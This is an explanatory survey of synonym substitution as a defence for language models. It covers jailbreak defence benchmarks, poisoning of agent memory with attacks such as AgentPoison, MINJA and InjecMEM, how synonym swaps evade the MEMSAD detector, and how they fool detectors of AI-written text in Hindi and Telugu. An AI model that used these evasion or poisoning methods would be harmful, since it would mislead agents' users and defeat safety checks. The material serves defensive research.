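Suppose a programmer asks a model to "write a Python function called total that adds up a list of prices." Synonym substitution changes "total" to "sum", so the model names the function sum. The rest of the program still calls total and stops with an error.

The new name could also cause a worse problem, because Python already has a built-in function called sum. The natural way to write the requested function is to call the built-in one, but a function that is itself named sum would call itself over and over until the program crashed.

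Even a list without wrong-sense entries wouldn't help the programmer, because "sum" is a good synonym for "total" here and a function's name has to stay exactly as written.

Replacing words with synonyms can do similar damage to quotations, text in other languages, people's names, passwords, chemical names and contracts. For example, a student might ask what the German word "Gift" means. The answer is "poison", but an English synonym list could change the question to ask about "present".

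A more selective program could leave code, quoted text and foreign words unchanged, but it would first have to recognise them. An attacker could also exploit these exceptions, for example by putting the altered words inside quotation marks.

### Free-form answers and whole sentences

A certificate for a classifier concerns a single correct label, which free-form answers don't have. Two good explanations of photosynthesis may not share a single sentence, so requiring proof that the output never changes would be far too strict. SAFER's vote has the same problem because it needs many copies of a text to produce the same answer.

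One way around this is to certify a yes-or-no property, such as whether a safety model classes a prompt as harmful. The guarantee then depends on the safety model's accuracy. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on 90.7% of them. Llama Guard, a model built for this kind of check, agreed on 72.0% and missed 60.9% of the harmful cases, so a proof that its output can't change would often guarantee a wrong answer.

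Attackers can also rephrase a request, spread it over several sentences or translate it. Chao and colleagues cite published jailbreak methods that use rephrasing and translation. A list with one entry per word can't describe these changes, so no certificate over the list can cover them. For example, "He kicked the bucket" and "He died" mean the same thing, but no list of word pairs connects them, and replacing "bucket" with its synonym "pail" loses the idiom's meaning.

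### Synonym swaps against an agent's memory

Attackers can still use synonym swaps against newer systems. Some AI agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve the ones most relevant to a new query. An attacker who gets a false or malicious note into this memory may influence the agent in many later conversations.

The agent in Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, turns each note and query into a vector and retrieves the five notes nearest to the query. A poisoned note has to be close to the queries it targets, or the agent will never retrieve it. The detector uses this closeness as a warning sign. For a new note c, it calculates

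score(c) = ½ × highest similarity to a recent query + ½ × average similarity to recent queries,

and rejects the note if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless notes.

An attacker could try to avoid detection by gradually moving the note's vector away from the queries, but this would also make retrieval less likely. Gowda proves that this tradeoff holds if the score uses only the highest similarity and the vector can move smoothly. Replacing a word, however, makes the vector jump. If each swap moves the vector by at most ε, then r swaps change both the detector's score and the similarity used for retrieval by at most rε. With about five swaps and the measured ε of 0.004, each changes by at most about 0.02.

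The attacker in the test had just over 60 synonym pairs and chose swaps that lowered the score but still let the agent retrieve the note. The table shows the share of poisoned notes that the detector caught in each of three attacks. The last two columns are for an extended detector that also checks whether a note's short letter sequences differ from those in harmless notes.

| Attack | Original notes | After synonym swaps | Original notes, with letter check | After synonym swaps, with letter check |
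|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MINJA | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The detector missed every InjecMEM note altered with synonyms, but it had caught only a fifth of them before the swaps. That would be three notes if this test used 15, like the main experiment. The loss is small because the limit of 0.02, which keeps retrieval almost unchanged as the attacker wants, also prevents the score from falling far. Swaps can therefore hide only notes that were already close to the threshold.

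Another table in the same paper shows much higher evasion rates after synonym swaps, with 80% of MINJA notes and all AgentPoison notes evading the detector. Gowda attributes differences in MINJA's detection rate between tables to the number of poisoned notes and the queries used to set the threshold. AgentPoison relies on a trigger phrase in the user's query, and the detector catches its notes only if the defender sets the threshold with queries that contain the phrase. InjecMEM is the only attack that evades the detector completely in both tables.

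InjecMEM was also the least dangerous of the three. The agent retrieved an InjecMEM note for only 7% of queries, and GPT-4o-mini never carried out the attacker's instructions.

A defender could merge the listed synonyms before calculating the score, as SEM does for classifiers, but at best this would undo the swaps and bring detection of InjecMEM back to about 20%. The letter check helped more and used no synonym list, though it made no difference for MINJA.

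### Synonym lists for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

Most of the resources in earlier sections are in English or Chinese. For *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to build synonym lists in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil to test detectors of AI-written text. The paper calls the lists hand-curated in one place, but elsewhere describes extracting common words from the texts and prompting a large language model for substitutes. A model can produce such a list quickly, but the list then isn't an independent check on models' word knowledge.

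The test replaced every listed word in an AI-written text with a random synonym. The next table shows the AUC of three detectors that need no training examples. These detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

| Detector | Telugu, unaltered | Telugu, synonyms | Hindi, unaltered | Hindi, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
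| Log-Likelihood | 84.9% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 14.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83.5% | 63.9% | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| Binoculars | 86.2% | 68.7% | 76.0% | 20.9% |

The Hindi scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the detectors usually rated the altered AI texts as more human than texts by people. A random synonym is often less predictable than the word it replaces, which shifts the score toward "human", as the attacker wants.

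Synonym swaps hurt these three detectors more than paraphrasing did. The team paraphrased each text by translating it into Chinese and back. Binoculars had an AUC of 89.6% on paraphrased Telugu and 78.9% on paraphrased Hindi, both slightly higher than on unaltered text. A translation program produces likely wording, so its output may still look machine-written.

A trained detector did much better in Telugu. Devalla and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual relative of BERT, on unaltered examples, and its AUC was still 99.99% after the synonym swaps. In Hindi, its average AUC over seven kinds of attack was 99.4%, but its average F1 score was only 61.3%. It still ranked AI texts above human ones, but the threshold chosen on unaltered text no longer separated them. A defender could fix that by choosing a new threshold, but would need examples of attacked texts to do so.

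The lists also have the faults of their English counterparts. The substitutes for the Hindi word for "important" include words for "necessary", "chief" and "meaningful". The chain problem recurs because the program allows swaps between any two words in a group, so "necessary" can become "meaningful", although each was chosen only as a substitute for "important". Some of the altered texts have probably changed in meaning, but this matters less here than in other tests because a program still wrote most of the text.

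### Letting a model rewrite or check the text

A language model can replace the word list. It can reword a prompt based on the whole sentence, and it can handle phrases, other languages and words that no list contains. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study such defences, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. According to the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), they tested a perplexity filter, a step that rewrites the prompt or splits it into different tokens, and adversarial training.

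Jain and colleagues found standard adaptive attacks harder against language models than against image classifiers, because the available search methods for text were weak and required a lot of computation. They left open whether better search methods would make these attacks easier or whether filtering and rewriting work better for language than for images. The 2024 benchmark partly answers this for the perplexity filter. With the filter in place, Prompt with RS still succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 73% on Llama-2, even though nobody had designed its prompts to evade the filter.

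The next table compares all the defences in the benchmark on Vicuna, with success rates averaged over the four sets of stored prompts.

| Defence | What it does | Average success of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.0% |
| Dictionary removal | Deletes words missing from a dictionary | 64.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 62.5% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes 10% of the characters in each of ten copies and combines the results | 50.0% |
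| Synonym substitution | Replaces 5% of the words | 13.0% |
| Erase-and-Check | Erases up to 20 tokens and checks the shortened versions with a safety model | 10.5% |

Synonym substitution performed nearly as well as Erase-and-Check, which runs a safety model many times for each prompt. Chao and colleagues note that some of the defences make the system much slower, while replacing a few words takes almost no time.

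On Vicuna, the Prompt with RS attack succeeded 68% of the time against SmoothLLM and 2% of the time against synonym substitution. Some of the synonym defence's advantage may come from damaged requests, since a model can often still interpret a request with some wrong letters, but a wrong word may change its meaning. Semantic smoothing, a 2024 method related to SmoothLLM, makes its copies by rewording the prompt with a language model, which should preserve more of the meaning than random swaps.

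Gowda provides newer evidence on rewriting, from agent memory rather than jailbreaks. The memory system Mem0 has a language model reword each note before storing it. With a plain store, the agent retrieved an AgentPoison note for every targeted query that contained the trigger, but with Mem0 it retrieved none. The rate fell from 14% to 0% for the MINJA attack, but only from 7% to 5% for InjecMEM.

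AgentPoison depends on optimised wording, which the rewriting removed. InjecMEM uses broadly worded notes that match many queries, and those matches mostly survive rewording. The stored jailbreaks followed a similar pattern, with synonym substitution least effective against PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary English, and most effective against Prompt with RS.

Rewriting took about three seconds per note, while a plain store took less than a millisecond. Like a synonym list, rewriting also risks changing a name, a number or a line of code. A model can leave "total" unchanged when it is the name of a function, but this is not guaranteed.

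A model can also check a text without changing it. Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini whether each new note was legitimate or an attack. For each attack, the model correctly classified all 20 poisoned and 50 harmless notes, taking about 1.2 seconds per note. The task was fairly easy because the poisoned notes contained obvious commands, such as an instruction to override safety checks. Gowda warns that an attacker could phrase the commands more innocently.

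None of these tests included an attacker who wrote notes designed to survive the rewriting or deceive the checking model. Such an attacker could also target the model that cleans the text, since it has to process the text first. A word list has an advantage over a model here because a lookup table can't follow instructions hidden in the text.

### Drug names and database columns

Lists are more useful when the vocabulary is closed, meaning that someone maintains a complete register of the names. For example, RxNorm, a database from the US National Library of Medicine, links the brand names of drugs to their ingredients, such as Tylenol to acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain).

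A program could look up each drug brand name in a medical question and add the ingredient in brackets. The model would receive the same ingredient name whichever brand of the drug the user mentioned, and the user's own wording would stay in place. There is little risk of choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, because Tylenol contains acetaminophen regardless of the sentence it appears in.

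The program still has to match the whole product name. Tylenol PM also contains diphenhydramine, which makes people sleepy, so treating it as plain Tylenol would omit a drug. Brands differ between countries, and some products release the same ingredient slowly. Replacing the name with the ingredient would lose these details, which is a good reason to keep the name and add the ingredient.

Database questions have a closed vocabulary too. Suppose a model turns plain-English questions into queries for a company's staff database, which has 20 columns, including "surname" and "salary". An employee may ask for "last names" or "pay" instead. If the administrator lists five accepted names for each column, the list has 100 entries, few enough for a person to check every one.

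Several obstacles to certifying a prompt then disappear. A question that mentions three columns has 5³ = 125 versions, and a program can run them all, much as Robust Encodings does with the possible encodings of a misspelled sentence. Each query returns a table, so the program can compare the results exactly. If all 125 versions return the correct rows, no swap from the list can change the answer to that question.

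The check doesn't work when an employee writes "what people take home" instead of "pay", because the phrase isn't on the list. Unlike a general chatbot, the program has access to every column the phrase could refer to, so it can show the employee those columns and let them choose the one they mean.
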